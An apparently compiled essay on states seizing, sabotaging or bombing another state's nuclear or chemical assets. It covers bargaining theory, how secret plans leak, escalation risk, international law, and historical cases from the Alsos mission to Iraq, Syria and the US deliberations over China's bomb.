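# Seizing or disabling another state's dangerous assets: secrecy and the risk of war

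## What seizing or disabling another state's assets involves

States sometimes plan to seize, destroy or disable a dangerous asset that another state holds, such as a nuclear weapon or a stock of enriched uranium. They consider this when they fear that the holder will misuse the asset or lose control of it, and think waiting would be worse than acting. Such an operation can remove the danger without a full war, but it can also start one.

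### Taking, breaking and switching off

In a seizure, the acting state (the state that plans or carries out the operation) takes physical possession of the asset without the holder's consent. It has to find the asset, secure it and then guard it or carry it away, which usually means sending people to the site.

Disabling an asset makes it unusable where it is. Destruction, usually by bombing, is quick but conspicuous, and it works only on what the bombs can reach. Sabotage damages the asset from close up or from inside, through a planted charge, a faulty part or malicious code, and it may pass for an accident for a while. Remote shut-off requires a way to switch the asset off from a distance, so it suits electronics and software much better than material such as uranium.

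In removal by consent, the holder agrees to ship the asset out or dismantle it, typically in return for money, security promises or relief from sanctions. The distinction between consent and force is less clear when the holder agrees under threat of bombing. None of these methods removes the knowledge of how to build another.

RAND analyst Karl Mueller gives a wider list of methods in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which also includes assassination, coercive threats and psychological warfare. He notes that states have used or considered nearly all of these methods against countries developing nuclear weapons.

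Operations also differ in what the acting state tries to hide. A clandestine operation is meant to go unnoticed altogether, as when an agent secretly copies a document. In a covert operation, the effects may be visible, but the sponsor stays hidden or can deny its part, as with a fire in a centrifuge hall that nobody can trace to a culprit. An open operation hides neither the activity nor the sponsor, at least once it is under way. American usage is roughly the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022) quotes the statute on covert action, which defines it by the intention that the American role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Military doctrine uses "clandestine" for concealing the activity itself. A seizure can hardly stay clandestine after the holder next counts its stock.

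### Preventive attack, and why bargaining fails to avert it

A preemptive attack responds to a threat that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack tries to stop a danger expected later. A raid on missiles while their crews are fuelling them would be preemptive. An attack on a half-built bomb would be preventive, because the bomb does not yet pose an imminent threat. Mueller observes that preemptive war may be legal but that merely preventive war usually is not.

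Fighting harms both sides, so there should be some deal that both the attacker and its target would prefer to a preventive attack. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that the obstacle is a commitment problem, in which the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep its current promises later.

His model goes like this. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period. The rising state (here, the holder of a weapon that is nearly ready) makes a demand each period, and the other state accepts it or fights. If they fight now, the holder wins with probability p₁; from the next period on, with the weapon finished, it wins with the higher probability p₂. The winner takes everything from then on. Both sides discount the future by a factor δ per period, and war costs the other state c. Once the holder is stronger, it will demand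 p₂ + c(1 − δ), which is the most it can ask without provoking a war. It can promise today to ask for less, but nobody will enforce the promise. The best it can offer is to give up the whole prize during the one period in which it is still weak. When that is too little, the other state attacks, and the condition for this is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

As an example with invented numbers, suppose δ is 0.9, so that the whole stream is worth 10, and c is 1. Suppose also that the weapon would raise the holder's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. Fighting now gives the other state 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Accepting peace gives it 1 now and 0.2 in each later period, which is worth 2.8 after discounting, so it attacks. If the weapon raised the holder's chance only to 0.44, peace would be worth 5.14 to the other state, more than the 5 from fighting, and it would not attack.

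No state in this model is confused or especially greedy. In Fearon's account, the attacker fears the peace it will have to accept once the holder has grown stronger, even if it never expects the holder to attack it. The model also shows that a rising state may do better by giving up or limiting the source of its new strength, if that spares it an attack. Removing the assets with the holder's consent is a deal of this kind.

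Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism lies behind both preventive and preemptive war. It is less clear how often this mechanism is enough on its own to cause war. In Fearon's example of 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power but seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He concludes that the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself. A raid on a single plant or weapon fits the model only loosely, because it brings smaller losses and gains than a war and aims to prevent the shift to p₂.

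### How a plan becomes known

A secret plan can leak because officials talk. It needs planners, lawyers, money and often allies, and some of the people involved will oppose it or want the state that holds the assets to hear about it. American law increases the number of people who know. A covert action requires a written presidential authorisation, called a finding, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the intelligence committees of Congress must generally be told in advance. The Department of Defense generally informs the armed services committees of secret military operations after they have started. President Carter did not tell Congress in advance about the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, because he wanted to protect the operation.

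Spies and hackers who steal documents threaten a contingency plan more than they threaten a single raid. A contingency plan, which is for an event that may never happen, sits in files for years while successive staffs revise it, whereas a raid has to stay secret for only weeks or months.

Outsiders can see exercises and troop movements. Dan Reiter of Emory University points out in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), a discussion of covert intervention, that the more troops a state sends, the smaller its chance of hiding them. A small team can rehearse indoors, but a division that would have to hold a site for two weeks cannot.

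The holder can also infer that a rival plans to seize or disable its assets. It knows what it has and which states fear those assets, and it can ask what it would do in its rival's place. No security measure can prevent this, and the holder may just as easily infer a plan that does not exist.

Finally, a wrecked helicopter, a strange piece of code or an empty vault may expose the operation. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. He adds that smaller attacks are easier to conceal or deny but may achieve less. An acting state therefore often has to give up some secrecy to achieve more.

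We can't reliably estimate from history how often such plans leak, because the plans that never got out are missing from it. Reiter notes that states which wanted secrecy at the time often go on to conceal or destroy the records. The known cases are therefore useful mainly for learning how secrets fail.

### How a limited operation grows into a war

A holder that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them or move them first, which is known as use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Fearon illustrates the general problem with two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peaceful deal can hold if striking first improves a state's odds of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. For example, if a state wins with probability 0.7 by striking first and 0.4 by striking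 second, the gain from striking first is 0.3. If war costs each side 0.1 of what is at stake, the combined cost is only 0.2, so under any deal at least one side would do better by attacking. When the other side can seize or disable the holder's weapons, the holder gains more from striking first, because it may no longer have those weapons if it waits.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages ever cause war by themselves. Even in July 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, he does not find them reasoning that someone would have to strike whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages reduce the range of workable deals and so aggravate other disputes. Use-it-or-lose-it pressure likewise seems to make a crisis worse, and it probably matters only when a crisis already exists.

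Dispersal is the milder and perhaps more likely reaction. The holder spreads its weapons over more sites and keeps them moving, as journalists have reported Pakistan doing. This protects the weapons against a foreign raid but also puts them on public roads with fewer guards, where thieves or rebels could seize them or an accident could happen. A plan to keep weapons out of the wrong hands can therefore make theft or capture more likely once the holder learns of it.

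The holder may also retaliate, since it may still have missiles, agents, hackers and friendly militias after losing the asset. Mueller expects that a state trying to deter attacks on its AI projects would have to threaten the attacking country itself with more damage than the attack caused. Such threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would also hurt the state making them, and they may not work at all against attacks below some level of violence. Neither side knows for certain beforehand where that level lies.

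A third power may intervene because it is an ally of the state that holds the assets, has its own people at the site, or finds the fighting too near its border. Reiter gives the example of China in October 1950. UN forces had overrun North Korea, and American troops at the Chinese frontier threatened China directly, so China intervened on a scale far too large to hide.

The last route to war is misreading. A raid on one site may begin the same way as an invasion, with jammed radars and strikes on air defences. Mueller warns that a traceable attack on an enemy's military capabilities may do much to persuade the enemy that war is coming. The acting state could correct that impression by announcing its limited aim in advance, but doing so would wreck the raid. The historical record is somewhat reassuring, since Mueller considers the evidence strong that wars do not start by accident. A misreading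 leads to war only if a leader decides to fight because of it.

### Keeping quiet on both sides

Apart from any advantage of surprise, secrecy may help at this point by keeping the conflict limited. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that states often hide their military involvement to keep a war small, and that a rival who discovers it may stay silent for the same reason, which Carson calls collusion.

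His best-known case is the air war over Korea, where Soviet and American pilots fought each other for two years. An American intelligence review of July 1952 put 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet military personnel in the war and described a de facto air war between the Soviet Union and the UN forces. Neither the Soviet nor the American government told the public. John Schuessler of Texas A&M University, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, cites Soviet records in which Soviet crews claimed 1,097 enemy aircraft.

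Carson gives two reasons why silence limits a war. First, leaders on both sides avoid pressure from hawks at home, who would demand revenge if they knew. Second, a government that could embarrass its rival but refrains shows that it wants the fighting contained. Even after the press exposes an operation, the sponsor can still signal restraint by declining to admit it. For an attack on a weapons site, this would mean that if the acting state claims no credit, the holder is free to blame an accident and do nothing.

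By Carson's count, as Schuessler reports it, the escalation argument gets both the outcome and the process right in 12 of the 16 interventions in *Secret Wars*. But those are interventions in other people's wars, which Carson explicitly distinguishes from other covert operations. He also does not claim to have found a "master cause" of wartime secrecy, a phrase quoted in the Hudson Institute's review of the book. Schuessler's criticism matters most for seizures. He suspects that the great powers kept quiet because they could tolerate losing these wars, and he would not expect the same over Taiwan. A government watching foreign soldiers carry off its only nuclear weapons is surely closer to the Taiwan case, though one that has lost part of a programme it never admitted to having might find silence convenient.

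A capability kept secret before the event also cannot deter anyone. In the months before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders believed that Japan would not dare attack, and they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about an even chance of winning if it struck at once. Fearon argues that the Russians might have made concessions if they had believed that estimate. But Japan could not simply tell them, because they had no reason to take its word, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

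A state planning a raid faces the same trade-off. If the holder knew that a raid was ready and likely to work, it might stop enriching uranium or accept a deal, but it might also dig deeper tunnels. Some strategists accept that risk and want the threat made public. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for example, is the claim that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance and that this prospect deters such bids. The holder faces a different problem because, as Mueller points out, it is very hard to use threats of punishment to deter an attacker who expects to remain hidden.

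The two arguments partly concern different moments. The silence Carson describes is mostly useful after an operation, between governments that both know what happened, while the lack of a warning does harm beforehand. A state can try to combine warning and secrecy by declaring in general terms what it will not tolerate and hiding how it would act, but a vaguer warning is easier for the state holding the assets to disbelieve.

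### A rule for weighing the decision

A simple inequality shows how these considerations pull on each other. Acting pays only if

s·H > K + e·W.

Here s is the chance that the operation removes the danger, H is the expected harm if nobody acts, K is the direct loss from the operation, e is the added chance of a wider war and W is the loss from that war. The left side is the expected harm avoided and the right side is the expected loss from acting.

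The numbers that follow are invented. Let H be 100, K be 5 and W be 1,000. Suppose that keeping the plan secret gives s = 0.6 and e = 0.02. Suppose also that if the plan leaks, the holder moves or guards the asset, which halves s, and puts its forces on alert, which raises e to 0.05.

| Situation | s | e | Harm avoided, s·H | Price, K + e·W | Does acting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan stays secret | 0.6 | 0.02 | 60 | 25 | Yes |
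| Only the chance of success falls | 0.3 | 0.02 | 30 | 25 | Yes, just |
| Only the risk of war rises | 0.6 | 0.05 | 60 | 55 | Yes, just |
| Plan leaks, and both change | 0.3 | 0.05 | 30 | 55 | No |

With these numbers, neither change alone reverses the answer, but the leak does because it causes both. If the acting state has to launch without knowing whether the plan has leaked, it gains 35 if the secret has held and loses 25 if it hasn't, so launching is worth it on average as long as the chance of a leak is below about 58 percent. If the state learns of the leak in time, it can cancel, but the holder may already have scattered its weapons by then, so a plan can do harm even if it is never carried out.

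The weak point is e, which nobody can measure. With W at 1,000, an error of three percentage points in e changes the price by 30, six times the direct cost of the operation. An optimistic staff officer can therefore get the answer he wants by adjusting e alone.

The rule also treats success as all or nothing, but a strike may only delay the holder by two years, until it rebuilds the plant deeper underground. The rule assumes that a failed attempt leaves H unchanged, although failure might well convince the holder that it needs the weapon urgently. It compares acting only with doing nothing and leaves out negotiated removal, which might be better than both. It also adds up losses without accounting for who bears them or whether the operation is lawful.

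### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. A public warning that a state will bomb a facility therefore raises a legal question even before any attack. Removing the assets with the holder's genuine consent does not raise this question. The Security Council can authorise force under Article 42.

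The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter provides that nothing in the Charter shall impair the "inherent right" of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Lawyers disagree about what this permits before an attack begins. Some read it narrowly and literally, so that the right begins with the attack. Others take the word "inherent" to refer to an older right, which the drafters left intact and which covers an attack that is about to happen. The chapter *Charter of the United Nations 1945*, in the book *The Inherent Right of Self-Defence in International Law*, supports the broader reading, based on the drafting records. It concludes that the states of 1945 meant to bring the existing right into the Charter and protect it there.

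Even the broad reading helps a preventive attacker very little, since the danger is by definition not imminent. Defenders of preventive attack usually respond by stretching "imminent", arguing that with nuclear weapons, a state that waits for visible preparations has waited too long. Critics reply that almost any rival's weapons programme would then justify an attack, and the ban in Article 2(4) would forbid little.

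## The organisations that would carry out a seizure

Soldiers who can fight their way into a guarded tunnel can rarely also pack uranium safely, so a seizure of any size has to combine several organisations. The United States has published far more about its organisations than other countries have about theirs. It developed them largely by trial and error, starting in the Second World War.

### Alsos, 1943–45

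Scientists working on the Allied atomic bomb feared that Germany was ahead of them. In late 1943 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, approved a small team, the Alsos Mission, to follow the Allied armies and find out. Ordinary military intelligence could not do the job because the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb, had told it nothing about atomic energy. Marshall's memo, reprinted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), therefore let the project's director, General Leslie Groves, choose the scientists. They were to ask about all kinds of military research, "without disclosing our interest in any particular field". Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who later led them, had not worked on the bomb, so he could not give away its secrets if the Germans caught him.

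By the end of the war in Europe, the Alsos mission had 114 members, only 19 of them scientists. In November 1944 its members found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to building one. The mission continued anyway because Groves now wanted to keep the Soviet Union from getting German uranium and physicists.

The largest seizure was at Stassfurt, in the part of Germany due to become the Soviet occupation zone. An American infantry division captured the town in mid-April 1945. Alsos arrived two days later and found close to 1,100 tons of uranium ore, which Germany had taken from Belgium. An Army truck company took ten days and about 260 loads to remove it. Groves could not reach a plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, before the Red Army did, so he asked Marshall to have it destroyed, and 612 bombers wrecked it on 15 March.

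Secrecy hampered Groves in south-west Germany. The leading German physicists had moved their laboratories to an area promised to France. Groves asked for a change in the zone boundaries, but would not tell the State Department why. In the end, a column built around an engineer battalion cut across in front of the French army and took the area first. It found the physicists' experimental reactor in a cellar, but without its uranium and heavy water, which were buried in a nearby field. One physicist told his interrogators that the research records were in a sealed drum in the cesspool behind his house. Without scientists to question him, the soldiers might have found only the empty reactor.

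Alsos had unusually favourable conditions, though. Its 114 people followed whole armies, and the German state was collapsing, so nobody was left to retaliate. Even then, it did not get everything. A similar Soviet search found uranium that Soviet scientists later reckoned had saved them at least a year.

### Iraq, 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction (WMD) that turned out not to exist. The 75th Exploitation Task Force, which the Army had formed around the headquarters of an artillery brigade, followed the invasion and worked through a list of suspect sites. The Iraq Inquiry's *The search for WMD*, part of the official British investigation of the war, quotes a May 2003 report by Air Marshal Brian Burridge, who commanded the British forces. He thought the American headquarters had become fixated on its list and had expected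 to find proof at the first few sites. It then realised that there were far more other sites than it could search before looters destroyed the evidence.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had kept about 500 tonnes of natural uranium and nearly two tonnes of slightly enriched uranium under seal at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre south of Baghdad, so nobody had to search for it. American troops reached the complex in early April but did not keep looters out. Local people tipped uranium powder onto the ground and took the barrels home to store water. IAEA inspectors returned in June and accounted for almost all of the uranium, estimating that about 10 kilograms might be missing.

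This did little military harm because none of the uranium could have gone into a bomb without much more enrichment. Highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20 percent U-235 and typically about 90 percent when meant for weapons, would have posed a greater danger. The United States flew out the low-enriched uranium in 2004. The natural uranium stayed until a Canadian company bought it in 2008.

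Al Qaqaa, a huge explosives complex, was among the top 200 suspect sites at the start of the Iraq war, according to an intelligence official cited by the Los Angeles Times (2004). Weapons hunters got there on 8 May, a month after Baghdad fell, and found it stripped. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, blamed a shortage of troops for such losses. Planners had assumed that the Iraqi army would help guard the depots, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Many sites were still unsecured three and a half years later, and insurgents armed themselves from the stolen stocks.

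The Iraq Survey Group took over the search in June 2003 with about 1,400 people. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991. In a passage that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, the group's leaders complained that the first task force had looked for weapons to eliminate and had not gathered evidence of what had become of Iraq's programmes. Much of that evidence had since disappeared in the looting. The invasion had driven away the sites' Iraqi guards, and the invading force did not have enough soldiers to replace them.

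### Who does what in the American arrangement

Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the US headquarters for the most sensitive special operations, would handle the entry. Its best-known units are the Army's Delta Force and the Navy's SEAL Team 6. Both train to counter WMD, according to *Capturing Iran’s highly enriched uranium would require a large US ground force* (Bertrand, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). JSOC has also reportedly had the task of securing Pakistan's warheads in an emergency.

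Commandos depend on speed. The 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound took about 38 minutes, according to CBS News' *Why seizing Iran's nuclear stockpile would be "one of the riskiest" missions*, and defenders had little time to organise. Nuclear material takes much longer to deal with, so conventional troops have to hold a perimeter while others work. They also bring engineers who can clear rubble and keep a road or airstrip open. For Iran's uranium in 2026, Bertrand and colleagues report an estimate of dozens or hundreds of supporting soldiers, while a New York Post report summarised in Ynet's *US mulls sending special forces into Iran* (2026) puts the number in the thousands.

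The Army's 20th CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosives) Command supplies most of the soldiers who can handle what the commandos find. It has people on 19 bases in 16 states and, according to the U.S. Army, includes 75 percent of the Army's active-duty bomb-disposal technicians and specialists in these weapons.

The command's three Nuclear Disablement Teams, nicknamed Manhattan, Iron Maiden and Vandals, are the only such teams in the US military. According to DVIDS, the military's media service, they include officers trained in nuclear weapons, a bomb-disposal officer, a nuclear medical officer and a sergeant who specialises in radiation safety. Their official task is to disable a site and also to "exploit" it, which means gathering the kind of evidence that the first searchers in Iraq neglected. The aim is to deny an adversary "near-term" capability, so the Army treats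 disabling a plant as a way to delay an adversary. The teams and Army Rangers have practised seizing an underground facility together, and the U.S. Army has publicised the teams' training with special operations forces and Energy Department experts. Three teams could hardly deal with more than a few large sites at once.

The same command has ordnance companies, which specialise in making munitions safe. *US Mulls Plan to Snatch Enriched Uranium from Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (Doornbos and Galvin, 2026) cites a claim by the news site The High Side that one of these, the 21st Ordnance Company, would remove Iran's uranium. This is a press report, not an official assignment.

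The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, does the analysis. Its engineers and physicists estimate what a site contains, what would break it and where contamination would drift. This can take years. In June 2025 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described an officer at the agency who had been studying Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow since 2009.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, would package and remove the material. In May 2022 the department's Mobile Packaging Teams practised receiving and processing material from nuclear facilities during an exercise in Britain. An Army disablement team joined them for part of the exercise, including at the Sellafield nuclear site, according to the trade site Soldier Systems.

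The department had already shown what it could do with the owner's help. In Project Sapphire in 1994, Kazakhstan let the United States take about 600 kilograms of HEU left behind by the Soviet Union. CBS News' *What it could take for the U.S. to remove highly enriched uranium* describes how 31 specialists from the Defense and Energy departments arrived under cover of a humanitarian mission, with 450 crash-resistant drums. At first, only a padlock and a woman with a pistol protected the uranium. The specialists spent five or six weeks packing it, and the operation stayed secret. A raiding force might have to do the same packing within hours or days while an army tried to stop it, so it would be tempted to leave some material behind or blow it up on the spot.

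### Who makes them plan together

Until early 2017, US Strategic Command, which also runs the nuclear forces, coordinated the Pentagon's work against WMD. According to Defense One (2017), the command lost this job amid criticism that it had given the subject too little attention and money. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), the parent headquarters of JSOC, took over.

Accounts differ on the date because the transfer happened in stages. The Obama administration assigned the role to SOCOM in August 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Special Operations Forces (SOF)* (2018). After 18 months of joint preparation, SOCOM's deputy commander visited Strategic Command on 18 January 2017 to discuss the handover, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *USSOCOM deputy commander visits USSTRATCOM* (2017). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SOCOM Prepared for New WMD Mission* reports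 that SOCOM's commander, General Raymond Thomas, then told senators that his command had taken charge in January.

In American doctrine, a coordinating authority such as SOCOM can require other organisations to consult but cannot force them to agree, and it does not command their troops. Szymanski (2019), in *Statement of Vice Admiral Timothy G. Szymanski*, told Congress that this role was "very different and distinct" from the special forces' older job of carrying out operations against WMD. According to Defense One, SOCOM was well suited to finding loose weapons and making them safe but less suited to prevention and disaster response, especially when it was already running a worldwide campaign against terrorists.

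U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM) still seems to lead the Pentagon's counter-WMD mission. Bertrand and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it had done so for nearly a decade. The mission may not be a high priority, however. *Statement for the Record* (Anderson and Bradley, 2026) does not list it among the command's main aims. Anderson is the civilian official who oversees special operations, and Bradley is SOCOM's commander.

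### Who gives the order and who hears of it

A seizure would require an order from the president. For a military operation, the order goes through the secretary of defense to a combatant commander, usually the one responsible for the region.

If the president intends to hide the American role, the operation may count as a covert action and so require a presidential finding and advance notice to Congress. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit that notice to eight legislators: the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

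The statute exempts "traditional military activities" from its definition of covert action. According to the report that accompanied the exemption when Congress wrote it in 1991, it covers operations under a military commander, in a war that is under way or that the president has approved planning for, as long as the overall American role will be open. Troops could therefore secretly enter a tunnel during an acknowledged war without the operation counting as covert action.

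For military operations, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. A later law sets the same deadline for notifying the defence committees in writing of lethal or capture operations outside declared war zones. As a result, the president normally has to tell at least eight legislators before a dozen agents sabotage a centrifuge hall, but may be able to send thousands of soldiers to storm it and report the operation two days later.

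Presidents also have some choice between the military and Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) routes. Navy SEALs carried out the bin Laden raid under an admiral from the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), but the government treated it legally as a CIA operation. The government does not always notify Congress, either. According to the New York Times, it did not tell key members of Congress about a failed SEAL mission in North Korea in 2019, before or after the mission.

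### Syria's chemical weapons

In 2012, as Syria's civil war spread, American officials worried that President Bashar al-Assad would use his chemical weapons or lose them to militants. That November, the New York Times reported that the Pentagon had told the White House that seizing the weapons would require more than 75,000 troops. The figure came from unnamed officials rather than a published study, so outsiders can't check its assumptions. Syria later declared 23 chemical weapons sites, which works out to more than 3,000 troops per site, although many of them would have been moving supplies or protecting the routes between sites.

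General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the Senate a lower estimate in July 2013. He wrote that the operation would need "thousands" of special operations and other ground forces, a no-fly zone, and strikes by hundreds of aircraft and ships, and would cost over a billion dollars a month. But he expected this to secure only some of the chemical weapons. The two estimates are compatible if the larger one was for securing all of them.

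Syria's declared chemical weapons were removed without a foreign army going in. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its weapons. Syrian forces drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian ships took them away. Specialists on an American vessel, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea. The last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes that Syria had declared left the country in June 2014, months late.

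The 2013 agreement to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons removed far more of them than bombing could have, with almost none of the 75,000 troops the Pentagon had estimated a seizure would need. But it covered only the weapons Syria declared. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Troops might have found the hidden stocks, but the operation might also have gone as badly as the one in Iraq.

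### How the circle of people grows

Each organisation that joins a plan needs to know something about it, and it has its own superiors, suppliers and partners.

| Who joins | What they need to know | Who else may learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| JSOC | The target and the way in | Intelligence agencies, aircrews, builders of practice sites |
| Conventional troops | The region and roughly when | Transport staff, governments that lend bases, soldiers' families |
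| 20th CBRNE Command | The type and amount of material | Trainers, medical staff, equipment suppliers |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | The site's layout and construction | Contractors, other laboratories |
| Energy Department | The condition of the material and where it will go | The receiving site, carriers, transit countries |
| Congress | The purpose and the risks | From eight members to whole committees and their staff |

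A crude model shows how secrecy becomes harder to keep as more people know the plan. If each of n people has the same chance p of giving it away, and they act independently, the plan stays secret with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 10,000, an invented figure, Project Sapphire's 31 specialists would have a 99.7 percent chance of keeping the secret, and the 114 members of Alsos would have a 98.9 percent chance. For 1,000 people the chance would be about 90 percent, and for 75,000 it would be about 1 in 1,800.

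Most soldiers learn their destination only shortly before they leave, so the model exaggerates that part of the danger from large forces. But satellites can detect a large force gathering even if nobody talks, a danger the model understates. In October 2012 the New York Times revealed that more than 150 American planners and specialists were secretly in Jordan, preparing partly for the possibility that Syria would lose control of its chemical weapons. Commanders can restrict information to small groups, but people who don't know about a plan can't help with it or point out its mistakes, as Groves discovered with the State Department.

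### Other countries

Israel has recent experience of the combat part. In September 2024, about 120 soldiers from Shaldag, an air force commando unit, landed near Masyaf in Syria and destroyed an underground missile factory. They were on the ground for only a few hours, and their task was to destroy the site rather than remove material from it. The Israeli military made the raid public in January 2025. Israel also has Yahalom, an engineering unit that specialises in tunnels and explosives. Israel has disclosed much less about who would package and transport enriched uranium, so it may need American help for that.

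South Korea announced a special forces brigade of about 1,000 soldiers in 2017, but its publicised task was to attack North Korea's leadership in a war. South Korea also has a military command for defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its forces train with American forces to secure such weapons.

The Russian defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate guards and transports Russia's own nuclear warheads. There is little public evidence that Russia has a unit for seizing other countries' warheads. In March 2022, ordinary Russian invasion forces took Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Technicians from the state nuclear company Rosatom followed, and the Ukrainian staff kept running the reactors under guard. Russia wanted to control the plant rather than remove a danger, but it divided the work between soldiers and technical specialists, much as the Alsos mission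 had.

China's arrangements are the least documented. China has special forces and troops trained to deal with chemical and nuclear contamination, and foreign analysts often assume that if North Korea collapsed, China would try to secure the North Korean nuclear sites near its border. They infer this mainly from what China would have at stake. Chinese sources reveal very little about which units would go or who would handle the warheads.

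## China's bomb in 1964 and a sunken Soviet submarine: two American secrets

The more organisations join a plan, the more people can reveal it. This section compares two American secrets from the Cold War. In 1963 and 1964, officials in Washington studied how to stop China from building a nuclear bomb, but in the end took no action. In 1974, the CIA tried to raise a Soviet submarine that had sunk to the Pacific floor with nuclear missiles on board.

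### Looking for a way to stop China

Mao Zedong, China's leader, ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955. By the time John Kennedy became president in 1961, the Soviet Union had stopped helping, and American analysts knew little about the programme's progress. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the 1960s. Another remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese plants.

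*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, *International Security*, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the American response to China's nuclear program. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told the director of the CIA, John McCone, that the president considered a nuclear-armed China intolerable. Kennedy wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up trying to build a bomb.

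The Pentagon had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. The options in their report that April included propaganda, a blockade, sabotage, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air strikes and a single tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the report, still called open force unrealistic, because China might sign under pressure and then ignore the treaty. He thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether China gave in quickly or the fighting spread.

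In July the Pentagon asked the Chiefs for a contingency plan for a conventional air attack on the nuclear sites. They finished it in December. It needed so many flights that they suggested considering nuclear weapons instead. Nobody seems to have pursued the proposal.

Another possibility was to let the Nationalist government on Taiwan act instead. It had lost the Chinese civil war to Mao and still hoped to return to the mainland. Chiang Ching-kuo, the president's son and the head of its security services, came to Washington in September 1963. The CIA had invited him, though the public story was that the State Department had. Chiang asked for transport and technical help for a commando raid. Kennedy wondered whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without losing the planes. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed CIA-backed invasion of Cuba in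 1961.

McCone and Chiang agreed to set up a joint group to study such raids. That autumn the Americans had a Taiwanese pilot try to fly a U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou, where they believed China had a reactor making plutonium. They wanted to know whether the reactor was running, since they would not bomb it if it was, but the flight failed.

### The approach to Khrushchev

China and the Soviet Union were quarrelling openly, and Kennedy hoped that Moscow would help or at least stand aside. In May 1963 Bundy asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for a private talk about China's bomb. Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan for a NATO missile fleet, which would have given West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. A Pentagon official then wrote a paper for the coming test-ban talks in Moscow, proposing steps that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with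 joint American and Soviet air strikes.

Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that participants at a White House meeting on 21 June discussed the possibility of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities. According to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the government removed this passage when it printed the diary entry in its official series of diplomatic documents.

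Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, arrived in Moscow in July. Kennedy instructed him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme himself or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev would not discuss action against the programme. He said the bomb would make China more restrained, because those without nuclear weapons shouted loudest. He also would not isolate China over the test ban while France refused to join it too.

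By approaching Moscow, the Americans shared their secret with China's estranged ally, which could have passed it to Beijing. But Khrushchev had a reason to keep quiet. Burr and Richelson point out that he was competing with Mao for the loyalty of other communist parties, and any word of such talks would have damaged him too.

### Robert Johnson's case against an attack

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, was the first civilian official to examine in detail whether an attack made sense. (He was not related to Lyndon Johnson, who became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963.) In an October 1963 study, he had already argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same in return. He therefore expected China's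 leaders to keep the bomb to deter an attack on their own territory, and probably to remain cautious.

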